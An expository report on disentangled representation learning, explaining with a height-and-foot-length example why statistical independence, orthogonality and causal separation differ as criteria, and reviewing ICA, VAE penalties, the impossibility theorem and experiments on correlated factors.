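# Statistical independence, orthogonality and causal separation as criteria for disentangling explanatory factors

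## What are explanatory factors, and why is independence used to find them?

Disentangling means describing data by the separate factors that produced them, with one number for each factor. It is part of representation learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with finding useful descriptions of raw data such as images and sound. A photograph has millions of pixel values, but a much shorter list of quantities, such as the positions of the lamps and the shapes and surface materials of the objects, accounts for most of what it shows. The aim is to recover those quantities from the pixels.

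A person's height and foot length seem to be separate factors, because we can imagine someone being taller with the same feet, or having longer feet at the same height. Yet in any ordinary population, tall people mostly have long feet. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives hair length and gender as another pair that is clearly distinct but often statistically linked. Researchers have nevertheless tended to search for separate factors by looking for numbers that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of another. Height and foot length fail that test, which raises the question of whether we should expect separate factors to be independent and, if not, what makes them separate.

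### Factors, coordinates and generators

A *factor* is an underlying variable that helps to generate the observations. If the data are side-on pictures of people who differ only in height and foot length, those are the two factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual model of how such data arise, in which factor values are drawn from a probability distribution and then turned into an observation. The function that does the second step is the *generator*, which other authors call the mixing function or the decoder. In the example, it takes a height and a foot length and returns a picture.

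A learning program receives only the pictures. For each one, it computes a short list of numbers, called *latent coordinates*, which need not match the factors. A representation is *disentangled* when each latent coordinate depends on exactly one factor, up to reordering and rescaling. For example, a representation whose coordinates were foot length in inches and height in metres would be disentangled. One whose coordinates were overall body size and foot length relative to height would be entangled, but it need not have lost any information, since both factors could be calculated from the two numbers.

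Three more terms describe the generator and the population.

The *Jacobian* is the matrix of the generator's partial derivatives, with one column for each factor. The height column lists how fast each pixel changes as height increases and foot length stays fixed. The foot-length column lists how fast each pixel changes as foot length increases and height stays fixed.

The *support* is the set of factor combinations that can occur, however rarely. It is factorised when every combination of individually possible values can occur. Presumably nobody 1.5 metres tall has feet 35 centimetres long, so the support for height and foot length is not factorised at the extremes, though many unusual combinations do exist. Correlation alone does not rule combinations out. Altitude and temperature are correlated in nature, as Simon and colleagues point out, but a room on a mountain can be heated.

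An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so breaks its dependence on its usual causes. Age, genes and nutrition normally affect both height and foot length, but a surgeon who lengthens a patient's leg bones changes height without changing foot length. Causal separation, one of the main alternatives to independence, is based on this idea. Factors are causally separate when each can be set without changing the others, whatever values the others have.

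### Uncorrelated, independent, and independent given something else

Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, since linear correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two variables. *Marginal independence* is much stronger than zero correlation because it requires the joint distribution to equal the product of the separate ones, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), with nothing held fixed. *Conditional independence* given a third variable means that x and y are independent among cases that share a value of that variable.

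*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives an example of two variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. The pair (x, y) takes each of the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4. If x is 1, y must be 0, so knowing x tells us a lot about y. The table compares this pair with two others. The figures for schoolchildren are invented. Half the children are older, and each older child has an 80% chance of large shoes and, independently, an 80% chance of a high reading score. For a younger child, both chances are 20%.

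| Pair | Joint probabilities | Linear correlation | Marginally independent? | Conditionally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair coins | 1/4 for each of the four outcomes | 0 | Yes | No, given whether the coins match |
| Hyvärinen and Oja's four points | 1/4 for each point | 0 | No | Yes, given which of the two values is zero |
| Shoe size and reading score | Both high 0.34, both low 0.34, each mixed case 0.16 | 0.36 | No | Yes, given age group |

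Neither kind of independence implies the other. The coins are independent, but once someone learns that they match, the result of one determines the result of the other. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes the same effect with a burglar alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary much less likely. In work on disentanglement, "independent" nearly always means marginally independent, and "correlated factors" means factors that are dependent in the data, whether or not the dependence is linear. This report uses both terms in the same way.

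### From two microphones to "factors of variation"

Independence came into the subject from signal processing, through a problem called blind source separation. In Hyvärinen and Oja's version, two people speak at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the voices at a given instant, x₁ and x₂ are the recordings, and the weights depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. In matrix form this is x = As. Only x is known. If the weights were known too, simple algebra would recover the voices, but without them there are too many unknowns.

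Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the sources are independent and that at most one of them has a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Hyvärinen and Oja show why this helps, using an example of two independent sources, each spread evenly over a fixed range. Plotted against each other, the source values fill a square. Mixing them as x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ turns the square into a slanted parallelogram. The recordings x₁ and x₂ are no longer independent, because when x₁ is at its maximum, both sources must be at theirs, which fixes x₂. The edges of the parallelogram run along the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1), which are the columns of A, so one could work out the mixing from the shape.

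That trick works only for evenly spread sources, so practical algorithms rely on the more general fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An algorithm can search for the weighted combination of recordings that is as far from Gaussian as possible, and that combination will be a single voice. The order, loudness and sign of the voices stay undetermined, which rarely matters.

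ICA suits this problem because the voices have separate origins. They are only approximately independent, since people in conversation take turns, but Hyvärinen and Oja note that the assumption need not hold exactly. They also apply the method to electrical recordings of the brain and to patches of natural images, where it is less obvious that unrelated sources exist. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis*, by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, introduces ICA as a way of finding "underlying factors or components" in statistical data in general.

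Bengio and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning, using the phrase "factors of variation". They wrote that the factors behind a body of data "tend to change independently of each other" and that most of them stay the same from one observation to the next. They saw a resemblance to ICA but doubted that a linear mixture could describe complex real data. However, "tend to" is a loose claim, and in the same review they also assume that the factors in a good representation are related by simple, typically linear, dependencies, as in many laws of physics. They also left open how to turn disentangling into a training objective.

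Later work made the claim stricter. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues, attributes a two-part definition to Bengio and colleagues. A disentangled representation separates the "distinct, independent and informative" factors, and each latent variable responds to changes in one factor while staying relatively insensitive to changes in the others. The survey infers from this that the latent variables are statistically independent, and reports that most models and metrics assume this. The two parts can conflict. A representation with one coordinate for height and one for foot length fully satisfies the second part, but its coordinates are dependent because taller people tend to have longer feet.

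### How autoencoders penalise dependence

Most attempts to build independence into training have used the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latent coordinates z, usually as a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The decoder turns z back into an observation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises q(z|x) for differing from a fixed prior distribution p(z), normally a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z) and is zero only when the two are the same.

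Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a weight β on that penalty. For each observation their method maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term measures reconstruction, averaged over z drawn from q(z|x). With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 on images of chairs, 20 on synthetic faces and 250 on photographs of celebrities. They argued that a larger β puts "implicit independence pressure" on the coordinates because the prior's own coordinates are independent.

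In a standard VAE, marginal independence is a property of q(z), the average of q(z|x) over all the training data. The encoder's distribution for a single picture, q(z|x), already has independent coordinates because of how the network is built, but this is only conditional independence given the picture. For example, an encoder could encode each person's height and foot length with small, unrelated errors, and the two coordinates would still rise together across the population.

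*Total correlation* measures the dependence in that average:

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)).

Total correlation compares the joint distribution of the coordinates with the product of their separate distributions, and it is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. It is 0 for the coins in the table, about 0.1 bits for shoe size and reading score, and 1 bit for Hyvärinen and Oja's four points, even though their linear correlation is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, call the name unfortunate because the quantity measures every kind of dependence.

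Chen and colleagues also showed where total correlation sits inside the VAE penalty. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into three parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between the observation x and the code z, meaning how much information the code carries about the observation. The last part keeps each individual coordinate close to its prior. Because β multiplies all three parts, raising it penalizes dependence between coordinates more heavily, but it also penalizes the information in the code, so reconstructions get worse.

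FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, proposed, leaves the ordinary penalty at its usual weight and adds a separate one for dependence alone:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · TC(z).

Computing total correlation directly is impractical because q(z) is a mixture with one component for every training example. Kim and Mnih estimate it by taking a batch of codes and permuting each coordinate separately across the batch, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but removes any dependence between coordinates. They then train a second network, D, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes approximates the total correlation. If D cannot distinguish them, the coordinates are close to independent. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation without a second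 network.

A weaker option is to penalise only covariance. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, DIP-VAE, which pushes the covariance matrix of the coordinates towards the identity. It would not penalise the dependence between coordinates arranged like the four points.

The more targeted penalty did help on the benchmarks of the time. In an early workshop version of their paper, Kim and Mnih trained β-VAE and FactorVAE on small images of simple shapes. At its best setting for disentanglement, β-VAE had a reconstruction error above 60. FactorVAE disentangled better, with an error of about 40. Chen and colleagues remarked that there had been no strong evidence linking independent codes to disentanglement. In their own models, they found that lower total correlation went with higher disentanglement scores. In those tests, however, they had made the true factors independent by sampling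 each one uniformly and independently of the others.

Low total correlation is also easy to achieve with a useless code, since an encoder that ignores the picture and always returns the prior has a total correlation of zero. Kim and Mnih therefore call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentangling. It is necessary only if the factors themselves are independent. Height and foot length are correlated, so the correct coordinates have a positive total correlation and are penalized for it.

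The penalty usually applies to codes sampled from q(z|x), but users generally take the mean of q(z|x) as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means. One version of DIP-VAE, which penalises the covariance of the means directly, was the exception.

### The reasons for using independence

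The main reason for using independence was that it needs no labels. Kim and Mnih observe that people learn factors of variation without being told them, that labelling takes human time, and that human labels can be inconsistent or miss factors that are hard to see. A test that uses only the codes avoids the problems with labelling. A program can also estimate the dependence between coordinates as a number and reduce it during training, which it can't do with the requirement that each coordinate mean something.

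Another argument for independence is that it removes redundancy. If one coordinate partly predicts another, the code stores some of the same information twice. Chen and colleagues describe independent codes as compact and often meaningful. For the pictures of people, a code without redundancy might hold height and how much longer or shorter a person's feet are than their height would suggest. This code is efficient and sensible, but its second coordinate is not foot length, so compactness alone does not lead to the intended factors.

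Higgins and colleagues give a reason based on new combinations of factors. If a simulator draws shape, colour and size independently, it can produce small green apples, small red ones and big green ones, and a classifier that relies only on shape will cope with all of them. This is a good reason to want separate coordinates, but the example requires only that every combination can occur, which is a condition on the support of the distribution. The argument would still hold if nine out of ten green apples were small.

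Independence is easiest to justify when the sources really are unrelated, as in the setting ICA began with. The voices of two strangers talking in a room come close to this, as do the factors in a synthetic dataset where each factor was sampled independently. Kim and Mnih call their definition of disentanglement simplistic, since it allows neither correlations nor hierarchies among factors, and judge it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic data. They defended it as a first milestone that nobody had yet reached reliably.

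Higgins and colleagues also warned that independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled, because a method can find independent directions that do not line up with the factors. When the generator is nonlinear, many sets of coordinates can be independent and fit the data equally well.

### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Writers who want factors to be separate without requiring them to be independent often call them "orthogonal", a word with at least four meanings in this literature. Height and foot length are orthogonal under some of these meanings but not others.

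If we plot people's height along the bottom of a chart and their foot length up the side, the axes meet at a right angle, but the points for individual people still slope upwards because taller people tend to have longer feet. Any list of latent coordinates can be drawn on perpendicular axes, so we can't learn anything about the data from the right angle.

Statisticians treat covariance as a kind of inner product and call two variables orthogonal when their covariance under the data distribution is zero. Height and foot length are correlated, so they are not orthogonal in this sense. Whether two variables are orthogonal can depend on the population sampled. Principal component analysis, which describes data by their directions of greatest variance, produces both perpendicular directions and uncorrelated coordinates, which may be why people confuse these two meanings of orthogonality.

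*Perpendicular effects on observations.* Here the right angle is between columns of the Jacobian. Writing f for the generator, the condition is

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair of different factors, at every point.

Simon and colleagues propose defining factors as quantities whose small changes move the observation in perpendicular directions. Suppose that extra height alters only pixels above the ankle and extra foot length alters only pixels around the toes. No pixel responds to both changes, so the two directions are perpendicular. This does not depend on who is photographed. If the photographer switched to basketball players, the distribution of heights would change, but the directions at any given height and foot length would stay the same. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) treats perpendicularity as one of a wider family of conditions that define factors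 by how they act on observations rather than by how they are distributed. Another condition in this family is that factors act on entirely separate pixels.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts from a finite set of possible outcomes expressed as a product of basic factors. For example, the four results of two coin tosses are a product of the first toss and the second. A variable's history is the smallest set of basic factors that determines its value, and two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factors. The counterpart in a causal diagram is a pair of variables with no common ancestor. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that keeps the basic factors independent.

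The word "every" makes this stricter than ordinary independence. With two fair coins, the first toss is independent of whether the coins match. But the history of "match" includes both tosses, so the two variables are not orthogonal, and they become dependent if the second coin is biased. If it lands heads 70% of the time, the coins have a 70% chance of matching after a first head and a 30% chance after a first tail. Height and foot length are not orthogonal either, if the same genes help determine both.

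From here on, "orthogonal" without a qualifier means perpendicular effects on observations.

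## Does independence single out one set of factors?

If the true factors were height and foot length, and these were independent in some population, a program that searches for independent coordinates could still find the wrong pair, because other pairs of coordinates would also be independent.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Let h be height and f be foot length, both in standard units, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that both have Gaussian distributions. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

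u = (h + f)/√2

v = (f − h)/√2

Here u is overall body size and v is foot length relative to height, so the pair is entangled. Their covariance is

Cov(u, v) = ½ [Var(f) − Var(h) + Cov(h, f) − Cov(h, f)] = ½ (1 − 1) = 0.

For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. Body size and relative foot length are therefore independent too, and each has the same Gaussian distribution as height and foot length. Rotating the axes by any other angle would also give two independent variables with this distribution. The joint density of h and f depends only on h² + f², the squared distance from the centre, so the scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

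We can't tell from the pictures whether they were generated from h and f or from u and v. If one generator draws a person from h and f, another can take u and v, convert them back into h and f, and draw the same person. Both generators produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to factor analysis, an older statistical method that models measurements as mixtures of a few Gaussian factors. Their rough counting argument is that a Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, and n variables have only about n²/2 covariances, while a mixing matrix has n² unknown entries. They find it curious that VAEs usually assume Gaussian latent coordinates, because this brings the rotation problem into the new models.

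### Why linear mixtures are easier

Linear ICA avoids the problem by allowing at most one Gaussian source. Suppose instead that h and f are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their scatter plot then fills a square, as in Hyvärinen and Oja's example, and a 45-degree turn makes it a diamond. The covariance of u and v is still zero because h and f have equal variances. But u and v are no longer independent, since v must be 0 when u is at its largest and can be anything from −√2 to √2 when u is 0. Only turns of 90, 180 or 270 degrees restore the square, and these just swap the factors or reverse their signs.

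The same argument works for other shapes. An algorithm can first transform the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which leaves only a rotation (and perhaps a reflection) to find. Suppose that rotating h and f by an angle θ gives another independent pair. The logarithm of the new pair's joint density must then be a function of one coordinate plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the log densities of h and f, and assuming that these are smooth, that condition becomes

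sin θ cos θ [ℓ₂″(f) − ℓ₁″(h)] = 0 for all values of h and f.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, ℓ₁″(h) must equal ℓ₂″(f) for every combination of h and f. Since h can change while f stays the same, both second derivatives must be constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the distribution is Gaussian. The rotated factors can therefore be independent only if both sources are Gaussian. This is the two-variable case of a proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of sources. A single Gaussian source can still be identified, because mixing it with a non-Gaussian source would break independence.

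The general theorem is usually credited to Pierre Comon's 1994 work, though its mathematics goes back to the 1950s. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that, as a consequence, an algorithm need only make each pair of coordinates independent. For linear mixtures, independence therefore singles out the sources, apart from their order, scale and sign.

### Independent coordinates from almost any data

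Pictures depend nonlinearly on height and foot length, and the result fails for nonlinear generators. In 1952 the mathematician Georges Darmois showed how to construct independent coordinates from almost any continuous data. For two variables, x₁ and x₂, his method has two steps.

1. Replace x₁ by its quantile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), which is the share of the population with a value no higher than x₁.
2. Replace x₂ by its quantile among cases with the same x₁, which is y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

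Suppose that x₁ is height and x₂ is foot length, so y₂ is a person's foot-length quantile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of people fall in the bottom tenth for foot length, another tenth in the next, and so on. y₂ is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, which makes it independent of height. The recipe also keeps all the information, because we can look up a person's height from y₁, then use that height and y₂ to look up their foot length. With more variables, each one becomes a quantile given all the earlier ones.

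The original variables need not be independent. In a more realistic population, with invented figures, height and foot length are both Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.8. Heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and foot lengths average 25 cm with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. The table gives the coordinates of someone 180 cm tall with feet 26.2 cm long, depending on which variable comes first.

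| Starting variable | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 84th percentile for height | 50th percentile for foot length among people this tall |
| Foot length | 79th percentile for foot length | 73rd percentile for height among people with feet this long |

Both descriptions have independent coordinates, but the coordinates differ. Neither description has one coordinate for height and another for foot length. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes both points in general form. Reordering the variables gives a different solution, and the outputs are independent even if the true sources were not.

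There are many more solutions than these two. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we can transform the data before we start, so the first coordinate could be the quantile of height plus ten times foot length, or of almost any other combination. Requiring the coordinates to have particular non-Gaussian distributions does not help either, because we can stretch each one separately to give it any distribution we like without making the coordinates dependent.

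Finding independent coordinates is therefore no evidence of having found the factors. Darmois's two steps can turn even a thoroughly entangled code for the pictures into one with a total correlation of exactly zero.

### The impossibility theorem

If we apply Darmois's recipe to the true factors, the first coordinate still depends on only one of them. But Locatello and colleagues proved that if z consists of at least two independent factors with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions m such that m(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and every coordinate of m(z) changes with every factor at almost every point.

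The proof builds such a function out of the Gaussian rotation:

1. Turn each factor into its quantile.
2. Turn each quantile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values so that every new value mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, in the population where height and foot length are independent, someone at the 84th percentile for height and the 50th for foot length has Gaussian values of about 1 and 0. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes these to 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. An ordinary rotation of evenly spread factors would be detectable because it would turn their square into a diamond. The function m instead maps the square onto itself, moving the points within it while keeping them evenly spread.

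Suppose a generator g produces pictures from the true factors z. A second generator that takes m(z), undoes m and then applies g would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, from coordinates that are just as independent. A method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish the two generators, so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to z or m(z).

The theorem covers independent factors, unlabelled observations and generators with no restriction on their form. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. Gresele and colleagues note that, by Darmois's construction, assuming any fixed distribution for the factors is not enough to identify them when observations are separate random draws, whether or not the factors are independent.

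### The experiment with 12,000 models

In the same 2019 paper, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the methods of the time worked in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image datasets. They ran each method on each dataset at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. They then used the true factor values to score the models on six measures of disentanglement.

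On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and estimated total correlation had no consistent relationship with disentanglement, so a user could not find a good run by keeping the model with the most independent coordinates. Another approach was to find a good setting on one labelled data set and use it elsewhere. With the same data set and measure but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning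 of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusion.

The theorem does not fully explain these results, because it allows any generator, whereas a particular network and training method will be more likely to produce some generators than others. Some runs scored well, which suggests that this bias sometimes led to the true factors, but penalising dependence was not enough to make this happen reliably. However, the researchers chose the six strengths for each method in advance and used the same network design throughout, so particular methods might have done better with more tuning.

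### What can restore uniqueness

Locatello and colleagues wrote that real generators may have structure that a method could exploit, and they did not conclude from the theorem that learning separate factors without labels is impossible. They asked researchers to state what structure they were assuming.

The proof depends on a second generator that undoes the mixing before drawing the picture. If we have grounds for ruling out that generator, the factors may become identifiable again. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that independent factors are identifiable if the generator preserves angles and some mild conditions hold, including that at most one factor is Gaussian. Requiring the generator to preserve volumes instead is not enough. Simon and colleagues proved a uniqueness result for independent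 factors with orthogonal effects, under some further assumptions about the generator.

Side information is another way to single out one set of factors. In a recording over time, each source must be independent of the other sources' past and future values as well as their present ones, so a false solution would have to meet many more constraints. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) uses several different views of the same sources. Interventions can also help by showing what changes when someone alters one factor alone.

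Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, give a result that needs neither side information nor interventions. They assume that the generator is a *local isometry*, meaning that a small change in the factors produces a change of the same size in the observation. If J is the Jacobian, the condition is

JᵀJ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The columns of J are then perpendicular and have length 1. One example is a white square moving over a black background, with its horizontal and vertical positions as the factors.

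The method has two stages. First, an existing algorithm, Hessian eigenmaps, finds each picture's nearest neighbours, works out the main directions of variation among them, and fits these local descriptions together. With unlimited data and a connected support, this recovers the factors up to a linear mixture. Ordinary linear ICA can then separate the factors if they are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. The isometry condition need not hold for the factors on their original scales, as long as it holds after some separate rescaling of each one.

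Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images generated by the neural network StyleGAN2. The images in each set varied in two ways, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. On one set of cat pictures, the average correlation between the learned coordinates and the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one autoencoder. The method recovered the factors in all eight sets, while the standard autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis.

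These were favourable conditions, since 3,000 images is a lot for two factors, and the researchers warn that the method can fail when data are sparser. They had also chosen the two directions inside StyleGAN2 by principal component analysis, which made the factors perpendicular within the network from the start and may have helped. A more basic limitation is that almost any smooth family of images has some coordinates that come close to satisfying the isometry condition, but these need not be the intended factors. The theorem applies only if the intended factors match those coordinates, up to rescaling and linear mixing.

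The second stage still relies on independence. If height and foot length were correlated, Hessian eigenmaps could at best recover them up to a linear mixture. ICA would then search that mixture for two independent factors, but height and foot length would not be independent.

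## What goes wrong when separate factors are correlated?

Height and foot length are correlated. Among the 389 children in *Pediatric foot anthropometry and its correlation with growth assessment*, the correlation was 0.65. In *Stature estimation from footprint measurements in Bangladeshi adults*, the highest correlation between height and a footprint measurement was 0.79 for men and women together, but only 0.59 among men and 0.51 among women. Sex probably accounts for part of the overall correlation, since men tend to be taller and have longer feet.

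Height and foot length are correlated in this population, so they are not a solution to a search for independent coordinates, however much data the program has. They were one of many solutions when the factors were independent.

### An example with a correlation of 0.8

Let h and f again be height and foot length in standard units, jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This time their correlation is 0.8. Define two new coordinates:

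size = (h + f)/√2

proportion = (h − f)/√2

These are the coordinates from the earlier Gaussian rotation, except that the sign of the difference is reversed, so a high proportion means small feet for one's height. Then

Var(size) = ½ (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.8

Var(proportion) = ½ (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.2

Cov(size, proportion) = ½ (1 − 1) = 0.

Size and proportion are therefore independent, as before, and their total correlation is zero. The total correlation of height and foot length is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.74 bits, so a penalty on total correlation favours size and proportion over height and foot length.

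Suppose someone's feet grow by 1 unit while their height stays the same. Size rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71, and proportion falls by the same amount, so both coordinates change even though only foot length has changed. Likewise, if size rises by 1 and proportion stays the same, height and foot length each rise by 0.71 units. With the standard deviations used earlier, 10 cm for height and 1.5 cm for foot length, the person becomes 7.1 cm taller and their feet become 1.1 cm longer.

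The wrong coordinates can also look right. Size has a correlation of 0.95 with both height and foot length, so anyone looking for a coordinate that tracks height would conclude that the program had found one, even though size tracks foot length equally well.

Rescaling size and proportion to variance 1 and rotating them gives other independent pairs. One such pair is height and (f − 0.8h)/0.6, which is foot length relative to other people of the same height. This pair matches Darmois's recipe, up to rescaling. An independent pair can therefore include height or foot length unchanged, but not both. In practice, a VAE is more likely to learn something close to size and proportion. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that VAEs align their coordinates with the main directions of variation in the data. Here those directions are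 size and proportion, provided that height and foot length affect the pictures about equally.

Which coordinates are independent also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a second population has the same spread of foot lengths but half the variance in height. The covariance of size and proportion becomes ½ (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so they are no longer independent. But one can still change a person's height without changing their foot length.

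Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, studied the case where the factors are known and the coordinates are linear. They looked for coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with their own factors, and proved that requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated with each other can only reduce the sum of these correlations. In our example, using height and foot length themselves as the coordinates gives correlations of 1. If the coordinates must be uncorrelated with each other, their formula gives a best pair with correlations of 0.89, so each coordinate captures 80% of the variance in its factor. If the height coordinate must be uncorrelated with foot length itself, the best choice is h − 0.8f, which captures only 36% of the variance in height.

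### Why a perfect fit requires entanglement

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, also use height and foot length as their opening example, and they proved a general version of the result. Their Proposition 1 makes these assumptions:

- The model has a fixed prior in which the latent coordinates are independent.
- The true factors are dependent in the data.
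- Some smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior.

Under these assumptions, a model can match the distribution of the data exactly only if its coordinates are entangled, and at least one entangled model does.

To see why, suppose that one coordinate depends only on height and the other only on foot length. The model draws its coordinates independently, so it must also generate heights and foot lengths independently. It will then produce far too many tall people with small feet. The proof measures this misfit as

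KL(p\*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = KL(p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)),

where x is a picture, c stands for the factors, p\* is the true distribution and p_θ is the model's. The right-hand side is zero only if the model's factors have the same distribution as the real ones, which is impossible when the model's are independent and the real ones are not. In our example, the smallest misfit that a disentangled model can achieve is the total correlation of height and foot length, 0.74 bits per picture.

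An entangled model can avoid the misfit. It samples two independent standard Gaussian values, multiplies them by √1.8 and √0.2 to get size and proportion, converts these into height and foot length, and draws the person.

This problem is worse than the one identified by the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. In that theorem, entangled and disentangled models fit the data equally well, so a training run could arrive at a disentangled one by chance. Here the disentangled model fits worse, so training for a better fit leads away from it.

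The equation above holds if each picture determines its factors. If the pictures were so blurred that many combinations of height and foot length looked the same, a disentangled model's misfit would be smaller and might vanish. The proposition also depends on the fixed, independent prior. A model that could learn a prior with a correlation of 0.8 could use height and foot length and fit perfectly. But a model that used size and proportion would fit just as well, so we would still need some other reason to choose between the two models.

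A VAE also maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood, and its networks learn some generators more easily than others. Träuble and colleagues therefore tested whether these biases were enough to separate correlated factors anyway.

### The experiment with correlated images

They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any supervision. The images came from three standard datasets: Shapes3D, which shows an object in a coloured room, dSprites, which shows simple flat shapes, and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. From these they made five variants, each with one correlated pair of factors. For a pair c₁ and c₂, they sampled training images with probability proportional to

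exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. Most images then fall in a band where the factors rise together, and a smaller σ makes the band narrower and the correlation stronger. The values of σ were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, relative to the range of the factors. They sampled all the other factors uniformly and independently.

For each variant and strength, they trained the same six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had used, with six settings per method and five random seeds per setting, so each cell of the table below covers 180 models.

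Their main measure is a *pairwise entanglement score*. They trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent coordinates, and linked each factor to each coordinate with a weight for how much the prediction relied on it. They then removed the links with weights below a threshold. The score for two factors is the highest threshold at which they are still connected through shared coordinates, so a higher score means the two are harder to separate. The last column gives the median score for all the other pairs of factors in the same models.

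| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | not run | not run | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | not run | not run | 0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
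| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the best disentanglement score at the strongest correlation and varied one coordinate at a time. They saw the same pattern as in our example. One coordinate changed object size and viewing angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. When the correlation was weak (σ = 0.7), the pair was only slightly more entangled than the other pairs.

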